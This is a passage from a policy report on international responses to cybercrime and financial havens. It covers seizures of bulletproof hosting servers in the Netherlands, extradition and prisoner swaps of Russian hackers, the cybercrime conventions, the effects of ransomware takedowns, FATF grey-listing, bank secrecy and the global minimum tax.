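The timing of the Dutch transfer is disputed. Andrey Nesterenko, who runs the Dutch internet provider MIRhosting, told Krebs's news site, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), that Stark's hardware and customers had gone to WorkTitans before the sanctions. The Dutch financial crime agency FIOD says only that much of the infrastructure moved "around the same period", according to Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026). The registry records can't settle the matter because they show that the addresses were transferred after the sanctions, but not who controlled the machines.

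The sanctions also had gaps. They mentioned PQ Hosting without listing it, according to Recorded Future, although some news reports said it was sanctioned too. They also left out MIRhosting, one of Stark's two main connections to the internet. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) points out that Krebs had identified MIRhosting in May 2024, a year before the sanctions. WorkTitans later connected to the internet entirely through MIRhosting.

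On 18 May 2026, FIOD searched three businesses and two data centres in the Netherlands, seized more than 800 servers and arrested Nesterenko and the director of WorkTitans. Customers received a message saying their data was lost and could not be recovered. Nesterenko denies evading sanctions or supporting cybercrime, and no court has ruled on the case.

Investigators suspect the two men of making economic resources available to sanctioned parties. The sanctions did eventually help, because they made it a crime to do business with Stark and gave FIOD grounds for a raid. But the year's delay gave attackers time to use the networks. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant found that in the week of Denmark's local elections in November 2025, pro-Russian attackers used WorkTitans and MIRhosting more than any other networks against Danish government bodies. MIRhosting says it saw no unusual traffic that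 week.

### Faster raids

Zservers had much less time to move its servers. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned this Russian host on 11 February 2025 for renting IP addresses to affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit, according to Willkie's *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions* (2025). The next day, Amsterdam police raided its office in the city and took down 127 servers, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam police raid office tied to alleged Russian cybercrime outfit ZServers*. They had been investigating for more than a year. Preparing a raid before announcing sanctions seems much better than the reverse, since it is hard to move 127 servers in a day.

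In November 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 servers used by a hosting company in The Hague and Zoetermeer, taking thousands of virtual servers offline. The company had come up in more than 80 investigations since 2022, according to the Dutch police's *Thousands of servers seized in massive cybercrime investigation* (2025). The police did not name it, but TechRadar identified it as CrazyRDP in *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting* and expected it to return because no one had been arrested.

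In October 2026, American authorities seized Virtualine's main domain, and Dutch police took dozens of servers from a data centre in Limburg, which disconnected hundreds of virtual servers. They also obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. The authorities announced no arrests. Within hours, Virtualine posted an open letter on a second domain, disputing the allegations and claiming it could rebrand and build a new website within a day.

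This claim was partly advertising, because Virtualine needed to keep its customers. A new name and website might well take a day, but replacing the servers would take longer, and the police would still have the customer records. Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale politieactie tegen bulletproof hoster* reports that the police were already taking action against those customers. The records may be of limited use, though, because bulletproof hosts ask for little personal information and criminals often give false details.

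### Machines in the Netherlands and machines in Russia

| Host | Known locations of its machines | Servers seized |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | Netherlands, Finland, Bulgaria, United States, Russia | 127 |
| CrazyRDP | Netherlands | About 250 |
| Stark Industries | Netherlands, Russia and elsewhere | More than 800 |
| Virtualine | Netherlands and possibly elsewhere | Dozens |
| Media Land | Russia, China, Finland, Netherlands, United States | None announced with the 2026 indictment |

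(The locations for Zservers come from ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, which cites the US Treasury's sanctions office.)

Much supposedly unreachable hosting was therefore in countries where the police could raid the data centres. The hosts probably chose these countries for commercial reasons. Dutch data centres have fast connections to the rest of Europe, and a company is less likely to block traffic from a Dutch address than from a Russian one.

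But the list is biased, because police can only seize servers in places they can enter. All four seizures were in the Netherlands. A host with all its servers in Russia would never appear on such a list, however much crime it supported. These cases show that police could reach a large amount of criminal hosting, but not what share of the total it made up.

Media Land is a harder case. Its owner lives in St Petersburg, where it is headquartered, and one of its subsidiaries, Data Center Kirishi, is named after a Russian town. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the company in November 2025. In July 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* announced charges over attacks on 42 victims in 21 American states, with losses of more than $62 million. It also announced a reward of up to $10 million for information.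 A grand jury had returned the indictment in December 2024.

Media Land also used machines in the United States, Finland and the Netherlands, so a raid could reach that part of its network, but not the machines in Russia without Russian help. The charges and sanctions may stop the owner from travelling or using Western banks, but they don't shut down the servers in Russia.

Stark's network gives a more direct comparison, because its owners had split it. The Dutch part lost more than 800 servers, but a Dutch search warrant could not be used to seize machines in Russia. The Russian part had gone to UFO Hosting, a company that Recorded Future thought had been set up or repurposed to take it over. In May 2025, UFO Hosting was announcing 21 blocks of 256 addresses, or 5,376 in all.

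Sanctions can still hinder a host in Russia. In July 2026, the EU sanctioned two more Russian hosting companies, freezing their assets in the EU and banning anyone there from doing business with them (Netherlands Public Prosecution Service, *New EU sanctions crucial step in international fight against cybercrime*, 2026). A sanctioned host can lose its foreign data centres and upstream providers. However, sanctions are hard to keep up to date because hosts can operate under new company names. The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, another Russian host, in July 2025 (*Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, 2025). By November, the United States and Britain had also sanctioned Hypercore, which they had determined to be a front for Aeza (Baker McKenzie, *US, UK and Australia Jointly Sanction Russian Cybercrime Service Providers*).

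When both the owner and the machines are in Russia, other countries can block the host's addresses or press its upstream providers to drop it. Blocking, somewhat like a buffer zone, protects the networks that do it but leaves the source intact, and those networks have to update their blocklists whenever the addresses change. Removing the machines would require the Russian authorities to act. If they are able to act but unwilling, better police work elsewhere will not change their decision.

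### Telling disruption from removal

A host counts as removed when its machines and data are gone and the same operation does not return under another name. A host that goes offline may only have moved. Researchers can check for removal in several ways, but each can be misleading when used alone.

**Routing visibility** is the share of monitored networks that still have a route to the host's addresses. After the October seizure, the security company Silent Push found that the visibility of Omegatech, one of Virtualine's other names, had dropped very low, but that parts of the network were still reachable. Silent Push also counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their network numbers in the previous 12 months. But American and British agencies warn that a host can get a new number in two to five business days and move the same addresses to it. A host that lost its number once a year would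 then be offline for at most about a week, or 2% of the time. Keeping it offline for half the year would mean taking its number away 26 times.

**Traffic patterns** can show whether the same operation has reappeared elsewhere. GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game* used sensors across the internet that record who is scanning for vulnerable machines. Activity from Stark's old network number fell sharply in the week of 20 October 2025 and had almost stopped by 10 November. But activity from WorkTitans, with nearly identical scanning behaviour, had been growing since 25 August, so the drop alone was not good evidence that the sanctions had worked. Of the 35 VPN services (which hide a user's location) that GreyNoise had seen on the old network, 24 also appeared on the new one.

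Payments to a host show whether customers are still buying its services. The analytics company TRM Labs found that Virtualine had received nearly a fifth of the illicit cryptocurrency going to the bulletproof hosts it tracked in 2026, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). A fall in these payments would indicate progress only if payments to other hosts did not rise by a similar amount. Payments could also appear to fall because Virtualine had started using new addresses not yet linked to it. TRM described the October operation as a disruption because customers might still be able to reach the servers behind the seized domain.

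**Harm** is the measure that matters most to victims, but it is hard to attribute to one host. Spam was unusually easy to count in 2008, and McColo had such a large share of the market that the effect of disconnecting it was obvious within hours. Ransomware attacks are much rarer than spam, many victims don't disclose them, and a gang may attack months after renting a server.

The result of these checks depends on when they are made. McColo's disconnection would have looked successful the next day but would have shown almost no effect five months later. Stark's traffic took nearly six months after the sanctions to finish moving. An agency should therefore follow the addresses, the operators and the customers for at least that long before it claims to have removed a host. Even then, customers with backups elsewhere may have lost only the rent they had paid.

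## Reaching operators whose state will not hand them over

Criminals who lose a server can rent another, so police also try to arrest the people who run ransomware gangs and botnets. Many of them live in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens.

### Why a state can refuse

In extradition, one state hands over a suspect or convict to another. This normally requires a treaty, and the United States and Russia have none with each other. A court in the country holding the suspect checks that the request meets the legal conditions, then a minister usually makes the final decision, and either can block the extradition.

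Extradition commonly requires dual criminality, meaning the act must be a crime in both countries. In May 2000, the ILOVEYOU computer worm spread from the Philippines to millions of machines worldwide. Investigators found a suspect, Onel de Guzman, but the Philippines had no law against what he had done, so prosecutors dropped the case and he could not be extradited. A willing government can remove this obstacle quickly. The Philippines passed a law against hacking within weeks.

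A constitutional ban is much harder to remove. Article 61 of Russia's constitution forbids the state to hand over a Russian citizen to another country. But such bans are also common in countries that cooperate with foreign police. Germany extradites its citizens only to other EU members and international courts, and Brazil does not extradite people who were born Brazilian. These countries can try their own citizens for crimes against foreigners, so a ban on extradition does not make a country a haven if its courts hold those trials.

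### States that tolerate hackers and states that employ them

The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that Russia rarely prosecutes its own hackers. Several Russian-speaking gangs have written ransomware that shuts itself down on computers set to Russian, which suggests that they expect to be left alone as long as their victims are foreign. But Recorded Future (2025) found that Russian police made a series of high-profile arrests and seizures after Operation Endgame, an international campaign against ransomware operators and money launderers that began in May 2024.

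Some states go further and employ criminals. In 2017 the United States charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing hackers who broke into 500 million Yahoo accounts. *Evil Corp* (2024), a paper by Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and the Australian Federal Police, describes the fullest case, a Moscow gang. Maksim Yakubets ran the gang with his father, brother and cousins, and it extorted about $300 million over at least ten years. Before 2019, Russian intelligence services assigned it cyberattacks and espionage operations against NATO allies. Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior FSB officer, introduced the gang to them. After the United States charged Yakubets in December 2019, Benderskiy gave senior members security and made sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them.

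These claims rest partly on intelligence that the three agencies have not published, so outsiders cannot check all of them. If the claims are true, asking Russia to prosecute Evil Corp would have meant asking it to give up people who worked for the Russian state. A state that merely tolerates hackers has less to lose, and might arrest some of them in return for something it wants.

### Waiting for suspects to travel

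An operator is safe from extradition only while he stays in his own country. Prosecutors can therefore keep the charges secret ("sealed") and wait for him to travel abroad.

Roman Seleznev, who sold stolen payment card data, went to the Maldives in 2014. The Maldives had no extradition treaty with the United States, but its police detained him at the airport and handed him to American agents, who flew him to Guam. Russia called this a kidnapping. In 2017 an American court sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

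Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, a Russian co-founder of the bitcoin exchange BTC-e, while he was on a beach holiday in 2017. The United States, France and Russia all requested his extradition, Russia on a much smaller fraud charge. Greece sent him first to France, where he served a sentence for money laundering, and he did not reach the United States until 2022. A rival request from the suspect's own country can therefore cause years of delay even if it fails.

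Swiss police arrested Vladislav Klyushin in 2021 when he arrived for a skiing trip. His group had stolen companies' unpublished financial results and traded on them. Switzerland extradited him that December, and he was later sentenced to nine years in prison.

The method still works. Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand extradited three more Russian suspects to the United States between June and early September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). One of them, Searzhudin Aktulayev, allegedly sent malicious files to about 80,000 users of a freelance work website in 2016 and 2017. Cyprus arrested him about eight years later, in May 2025, and took another 15 months to extradite him. But arrests of Russian hackers abroad are relatively rare these days, according to Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*.

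Secrecy matters because operators who learn of the charges against them can stop travelling. Suppose an operator makes one trip a year to a country willing to arrest him, and police there have a 20% chance of catching him each time. The chance that they catch him within ten years is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If he stops travelling, the chance falls to almost zero.

### Public charges, rewards and sanctions

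Prosecutors give up that advantage when they publish charges, but publicity can hurt a group whose leaders they have little hope of catching. The charges against Yakubets came with a reward of up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest, but nobody had caught him by October 2024. The three agencies report that the 2019 measures nevertheless caused mistrust and paranoia within the gang, whose members abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements.

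The US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp at the same time. This threatened the gang's income, because the US can punish American companies that pay ransoms to sanctioned groups. To hide its identity, Evil Corp stopped using Dridex, the malicious software it had built its business on, and released ransomware under a series of new names. This sometimes worked, and one victim of its Phoenix Locker ransomware paid $40 million, the largest ransom on record at the time. Since 2022 some members have used LockBit, a ransomware service run by another group.

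The agencies conclude that Evil Corp's success and influence have declined since late 2019, but they are judging their own operation, and the gang had begun to split in mid-2019, before the sanctions. Its repeated name changes also make any decline hard to measure. Still, the sanctions did make it abandon a profitable method, which is more than the reward achieved. The National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) reports that Britain added sanctions on 16 members in October 2024. One of them was Yakubets's deputy, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, whom investigators had identified as a LockBit user.

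### The REvil arrests: a test of the host

The remaining option is to ask the host government to act. In 2021, the ransomware gang REvil used software from the Florida company Kaseya to attack thousands of businesses around the world. In a call, President Joe Biden urged President Vladimir Putin to act against such criminals. In January 2022, Russian police raided addresses across the country and detained 14 REvil suspects.

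The raids showed that Russia could act when it wanted to. In the terms used for havens, it was an unwilling host that had briefly become willing. Weeks later it invaded Ukraine, and the case almost disappeared from the news.

Only eight of the 14 came to court. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years for offences related to hacking and money laundering, according to The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. The other four received five years each in June 2025 and were released the same day. They were convicted of trafficking in stolen card data and using malicious software, charges unrelated to REvil's big ransomware attacks. The court also confiscated three cars and over $1 million in cash from two of them.

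Credit for time in custody helps explain their release. Russian law counts each day in a remand prison as a day and a half in an ordinary penal colony, so the nearly three and a half years since the raids counted as slightly more than five. If the first four got the same credit, they had between about four months and two years left to serve when the court sentenced them.

Russia's cooperation achieved something, but not much. Eight men spent years in custody, far more than American prosecutors could have achieved without Russian help. But REvil had already shut down in 2021, so the arrests did little to reduce its attacks, and no court has established who carried them out. The war makes it hard to know whether Russia would otherwise have gone further. Russia may have made the arrests mainly as a gesture before a confrontation it was already planning, in which case they are weak evidence that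 a phone call can change a host's policy.

### Prisoner swaps

Russia has recovered several operators whom other countries had arrested. On 1 August 2024, Russia and Western countries exchanged 24 prisoners, eight of whom went back to Russia. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that several of the eight were convicted cybercriminals, and the White House confirmed to CyberScoop that Seleznev and Klyushin were among them. The people Russia released included the Wall Street Journal reporter Evan Gershkovich.

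In February 2025 the United States returned Vinnik in exchange for Marc Fogel, an American teacher, according to Axios' *Russian crypto kingpin returns to Russia as part of swap* (2025). In a swap that April, Russia got back Arthur Petrov, who was accused of exporting sensitive microelectronics rather than hacking, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US citizen jailed in Russia for $50 Ukraine donation released* (2025) reports.

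The January 2026 exchange was different because France traded a suspect whom the United States wanted. French police had arrested Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, at a Paris airport in June 2025. American prosecutors accused him of negotiating ransoms for a gang that attacked about 900 organisations, according to The Record's *Basketball player arrested for alleged ransomware ties freed in Russia-France prisoner swap*. He denies it. A Paris court approved his extradition, but the prime minister never signed the order, as Anews' *Russia exchanges jailed French academic for basketball player held in Paris* (2026) reports. France instead exchanged him for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher whom Russia had imprisoned under its "foreign agent" law. RFE/RL's *Diplomatic Breakthrough* (2026) links the deal to signs that the two governments wanted to restore relations.

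| Operator | Arrested | Returned to Russia | Time in custody | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seleznev | Maldives, July 2014 | August 2024 | 10 years | 27 years |
| Vinnik | Greece, July 2017 | February 2025 | 7½ years | 5 years in France, none yet in the US |
| Klyushin | Switzerland, March 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 4 months | 9 years |
| Kasatkin | France, June 2025 | January 2026 | Under 7 months | No trial |

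(Russia also freed an American, Stephen Hubbard, in October 2026, but RFE/RL's *US Citizen Accused By Moscow Of Fighting For Ukraine Released* describes this as an apparent goodwill gesture.)

Swaps reduce deterrence, but how much depends on how likely an operator thinks a swap is. Suppose he faces ten years in prison and has a 20% chance of a swap after three. His expected time in prison is 8.6 years, only 14% less than the full term. With an 80% chance, it is 4.4 years. Most hackers probably can't count on being chosen. Seleznev's father was a member of the Russian parliament, and Klyushin's company had worked for the Russian government. Three of the four men in the table were also held for years before they went home.

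The other argument for arrests is that Russia has to give something up to get its people back. This is true, but it can obtain prisoners to trade fairly easily. In recent years it has arrested a number of foreigners, mainly Americans, and later exchanged them, according to *Russia Frees French Political Scholar in a Prisoner Swap* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Newsmax. Much of the harm from arresting a hacker can therefore fall on a teacher or researcher who had nothing to do with the case.

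Swaps do more damage to prison's other purpose, which is to stop people committing crimes while they are inside. A returned operator is free to start again from the haven, however many years he has served. The Kasatkin case also shows a weakness in relying on arrests in third countries. Those countries have their own citizens to protect, and a long extradition process gives Russia time to find one to exchange.

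### What the cybercrime conventions require

Two treaties are supposed to make cooperation easier. The Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001, and around 80 states have joined, including the United States and most of Europe. Members must criminalize certain acts, including hacking into computers and disrupting them, which removes many dual criminality problems. They must also give their police powers to preserve and obtain electronic evidence, and run a 24-hour contact point for foreign requests.

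Russia never joined, objecting in particular to a clause that lets investigators obtain data stored in another member state without asking that state's government, if someone entitled to disclose the data consents. Russia instead pressed for a UN treaty, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. It covers many of the same offences and also requires states to share electronic evidence about any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

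Seventy-two states signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi in October 2025. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports 96 signatories by 4 December 2026, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two thirds of the EU's members. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, also lists Russia, China, Iran and North Korea in its entry *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. The United States has not signed.

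The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, so nobody can use it yet. At the rate of the first 13 months, the other 37 would take more than 13 years, though the pace will probably pick up as parliaments finish their work.

Even in force, it would not bring a Russian hacker to an American court, because both conventions let a state refuse to extradite its own citizens. A state that refuses for this reason must put the case to its own prosecutors if the other state asks, but the REvil trials show how little that can produce. Members can also limit what they accept. Qatar has opted out of three articles, on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Vietnam will treat the convention as a basis for extradition only with states that do the same.

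Critics object that the UN convention may help governments pursue their opponents abroad. Tech Policy Press points out that the convention leaves "cybercrime" vague enough for each state to define in its own law. The duty to share evidence is wider still, because it covers serious crimes, and a government can make an act a serious crime by raising its maximum sentence. If criticising the president carries up to four years in prison, the government could ask other states for a critic's emails.

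Supporters reply that the text protects human rights and lets a state refuse requests it believes are politically motivated. The Record reported from Hanoi that Ghada Waly, the head of the UN's crime office, called the treaty a "vital tool". The critics have the stronger argument, because the right to refuse is a safeguard in a country with independent courts but does nothing for a dissident who has fled to a country whose government is willing to grant the request.

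Governments are already discussing a protocol to extend the treaty, with a UN meeting due in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft that covers extremism, public disorder and offences involving "historical content". China has proposed making companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. This could reach bulletproof hosts, but also many ordinary businesses. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds offences. In January 2026, negotiators failed to agree on what part human rights groups and other outsiders may play in the treaty's meetings.

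### Do arrests and takedowns reduce ransomware?

Tom Meurs, a researcher who spent four years with Dutch police cyber teams, found that the teams' operations disrupted about half of the ransomware groups they targeted. The groups that carried on usually attacked fewer and less prominent victims, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PhD student*. Some of the groups that stopped might have stopped anyway, since ransomware gangs often break up or change their names.

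An intervention can affect one group differently from ransomware as a whole, and Smeets, MacColl and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures* for measuring the two effects separately. In LockBit's case, for example, police from several countries, led by the National Crime Agency, took over the group's systems in February 2024. The security company Cisco Talos ranked LockBit first among ransomware groups in its 2024 report and 35th in 2025. But in the first quarter of 2026 it was back up to fourth, with 163 victims, according to Check Point Research.

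Other gangs more than made up for LockBit's absence. Check Point counted 2,122 new victims on the gangs' websites in that quarter, compared with 977 in the first quarter of 2024. These lists are unreliable, because criminals write them and a victim who pays quickly may never appear, but such a large increase is probably at least partly real.

The analytics company Chainalysis found that total ransom payments fell by 8% in 2025 even though claimed victims rose by 50%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. The share of victims who paid fell from 63% to 29%. If these figures are accurate, about 31% fewer victims paid, but a higher typical payment made up for much of the loss. The 8% decline may shrink as analysts trace more payments from that year.

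The Record reports that Chainalysis also thinks police action broke up several large gangs into many small ones, some with ransomware so poorly made that victims can recover their files without paying. That could explain both more attacks and fewer payments. Better backups and less trust in criminals' promises could also explain the fall in payments, and no study has separated these causes. Police action has probably helped make ransomware less profitable per attack, but it has not made attacks rarer.

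## Pressing the host state: blacklists and market access

Arresting hackers abroad does not change the policy of the government that shelters them. Other states can try to change that policy by penalizing it, and they have done this most systematically with havens for laundered money and untaxed savings. These havens depend on foreign customers and foreign banks, so other states can put pressure on them by restricting their access to both.

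### The Task Force's lists

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to write standards against it, and FATF later extended them to cover the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. FATF has about 40 members, and most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow its standards. The standards are not legally binding, and FATF cannot fine or sanction anybody.

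FATF's first attempt at pressure was a list of "Non-Cooperative Countries or Territories". It named 15 in June 2000, including Russia, Israel and the Bahamas, and eight more in 2001. Some of the listed countries were not offshore financial centres, according to the encyclopedia entry *Financial Action Task Force blacklist*. FATF considered only non-members, so the listed countries could complain that its own members were exempt. It removed the last country, Myanmar, in October 2006.

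The current system dates from 2010 and has two lists, which FATF updates three times a year. The grey list names countries with weak controls that have agreed to a plan to fix them. It had 22 countries in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). In June FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force's June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026). It removed four more countries in October, which left 18.

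Only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the black list. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) asks governments to make their banks apply enhanced due diligence (extra checks on customers and payments) to such countries. In the worst cases, currently Iran and North Korea, it also calls for countermeasures, which can include cutting off business altogether. Myanmar could face countermeasures too if it makes no further progress by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

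Roughly once a decade, experts from other countries rate a country's laws and how well they work. Too many failing grades make the country eligible for the grey list. It then has some time to improve, and FATF lists it if it does too little.

Côte d'Ivoire is a recent example of a country leaving the FATF grey list. FATF listed it in October 2024, and it agreed to a plan that covered bank supervision, information on who owns companies, and prosecutions. In June 2026 FATF decided the country had substantially completed the plan and sent a team to check. It removed Côte d'Ivoire on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

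### Why banks do most of the work

The grey list imposes almost no requirements on anyone. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) states that FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence on the listed countries. Any financial harm therefore comes mainly from banks' own decisions.

Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book about the lists, explained the mechanism in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. National laws require banks to know who their customers are and to look harder at risky ones, and regulators fine banks that don't, with fines totaling nearly $2 billion in 2021. But the laws don't specify which customers are risky, so banks use the customer's country as one indicator, and a public list from an official body is easy to put into a formula. Governments also pass the lists on to firms. In Britain, for example, HM Treasury's *Money laundering advisory notice*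 (2026) bases its advice to firms on FATF's latest update.

A bank in a small country usually sends money abroad through a correspondent bank, a larger foreign bank that holds an account for it. Suppose the correspondent earns $1 million a year from this business, spends $600,000 checking the payments, and faces a 1% chance each year of a $100 million fine for something the checks miss. The expected fine is $1 million a year, which brings the total expected cost to $1.6 million, so the correspondent is better off leaving. If the business brought in $50 million a year, the correspondent would pay for the checks and stay.

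The penalty therefore falls hardest on small, poor countries, whatever FATF intends. Morse said that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now had one each, and that for a time no foreign bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru. Higher capital requirements also contributed to the banks' wider retreat. FATF has since told banks not to drop whole countries, but it has no direct control over the banks. Morse calls this process market enforcement in her paper *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019).

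### What a listing costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) gives the best-known estimate. It uses quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries. Gaps in the data reduced the main comparison to 81 countries, 28 of which had been on the grey list. Listed countries tend to have other problems that could put investors off, so the comparison has to allow for those. Including variants and combinations, Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, too many for an ordinary regression, so they used an algorithm that kept only those that helped to predict either capital inflows or listing.

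Inflows were an estimated 7.6% of GDP lower in the quarters around a country's listing, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending and other flows all fell. The drop is larger than about three quarters of the quarterly declines that such countries had during the global financial crisis, which seems a lot for a list that requires nothing of investors. The estimate falls to 4.8% if the comparison covers only one quarter on either side of the announcement instead of three.

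Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Their estimate may differ partly because they tried to exclude what banks had done before the announcement. They also found that countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list. They think this is because a correspondent relationship costs more to rebuild than to end.

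Other studies have found that blacklisting has little or no effect. Kida and Paetzold cite a 2009 study by Kudrle that found little systematic effect on 38 tax havens' share of offshore banking. Balakina and colleagues found no consistent effect on total bank flows in 126 countries. Results were mixed in a study of payment messages between banks, which found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad but did not consistently send fewer.

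An FATF listing seems most likely to reduce inflows modestly. The estimates vary with the countries and dates included, as Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge, and listings are rare enough that a few unusual cases can change the average. A small effect is also plausible because large banks buy detailed files on individual customers and consult many other lists, so FATF's opinion of a whole country may add little to what they know.

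The pressure of a blacklist can work even if being listed costs a country little, as long as its finance minister believes the cost is large. In many listed countries, local banks were the ones that raised the alarm and asked for stricter laws, which banks do not usually want.

### New laws and their effects

Morse's strongest evidence is about laws against financing terrorism. In 2009, about 20% of the countries that FATF would never list had a strong law of this kind, and none of the countries it would later list did. Five years after listing, almost all listed countries had one, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries over a similar period. She estimates that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt a strong law. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to do so than many listed countries.

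Some of this is automatic, since countries often had to pass the law to leave the list. But that requirement only works if they want to leave. Countries with the most cross-border banking complied fastest, as one would expect if they feared losing that business.

It is much less clear whether the laws reduced crime. Countries with comprehensive laws had fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks afterwards, but Morse cautioned that governments worried about terrorism may also have taken other measures. Nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder. FATF now rates how well a country's system works in addition to what its laws contain, and the results are poor. In the least developed countries, evaluators rated effectiveness as low for 84% of the outcomes they assessed, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

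Many of these governments are incapable hosts. The threat of listing can get them to pass a law, but it does not give them trained investigators or honest courts. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that FATF agreed in October to tailor its assessments for countries with little capacity.

### Bank secrecy and deposits that moved

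Tax havens attract foreigners' savings by not reporting them to the tax authorities in the savers' home countries. In 2009 the G20 governments threatened havens that refused to cooperate, and the havens responded by signing treaties with individual countries. A haven that signed one with France, for example, had to give France information about a French resident's account on request.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used data on bank deposits in havens to test the treaties' effects. Their results suggest that tax evaders moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their country rather than bringing it home. The havens that had cooperated least gained deposits as a result.

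After France and Switzerland agreed in August 2009 to exchange bank information on request, one of France's richest people was recorded discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with a wealth manager. The manager thought it was too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it back to France, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, according to the Financial Transparency Coalition's *The End of Banking Secrecy?* (2012).

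The treaties were also weak because a tax authority could only request information about a particular person, whom it had to suspect already. Johannesen and Zucman therefore argued for automatic exchange, in which banks report every foreign customer without waiting for a request.

The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), passed in 2010, requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. If a bank refuses, American payers must withhold 30% of certain payments to it, such as interest and dividends. A bank that received $10 million a year in American interest would lose $3 million, probably far more than it earned from a few tax evaders. The penalty applies wherever the bank is, so moving an account from one haven to another helps an American only if the new bank can do without American investments.

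Other countries adopted a shared version, the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014. Each year, a bank identifies where each account holder is resident for tax and reports the balance and income to its own tax authority, which passes the information to the authority in the holder's country of residence. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong, so a saver who wants secrecy has far fewer places to go than in 2009.

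The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris that Zucman directed, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion by individuals had fallen by a factor of about three in less than ten years. Households still held wealth worth about a tenth of world GDP in havens, but only about a quarter of it escaped tax, compared with most of it before. The estimate is uncertain because people hide the money it measures. Some banks fail to report accounts they should, and some savers have moved into assets that the standard does not cover, such as houses.

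### Collecting what the haven leaves untaxed

Companies also use havens, usually legally, by reporting their profits where tax is low. About 140 jurisdictions agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Unlike the lists and the bank reporting rules, this tax can work without the haven's cooperation.

Suppose a German company earns €100 million in a haven with a 3% tax rate. The haven has the first right to top the tax up to 15%. If it doesn't, Germany can collect the missing €12 million. If Germany had not adopted the minimum-tax rules, other countries where the company operates could collect it instead. This calculation leaves out a deduction for staff and equipment in the haven.

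| Situation | Haven collects | Germany collects | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax | €3 million | Nothing | €3 million |
| Minimum tax, haven keeps its 3% rate | €3 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| Minimum tax, haven adds its own top-up | €15 million | Nothing | €15 million |

Under the minimum tax, the company pays €15 million whatever the haven does, so a low rate no longer attracts it. The haven gives up €12 million by holding out. The tax removes most of the gain from refusing, and nobody has to pay the haven to join. Bermuda, which previously had no corporate income tax, introduced a 15% tax on large groups in 2025.

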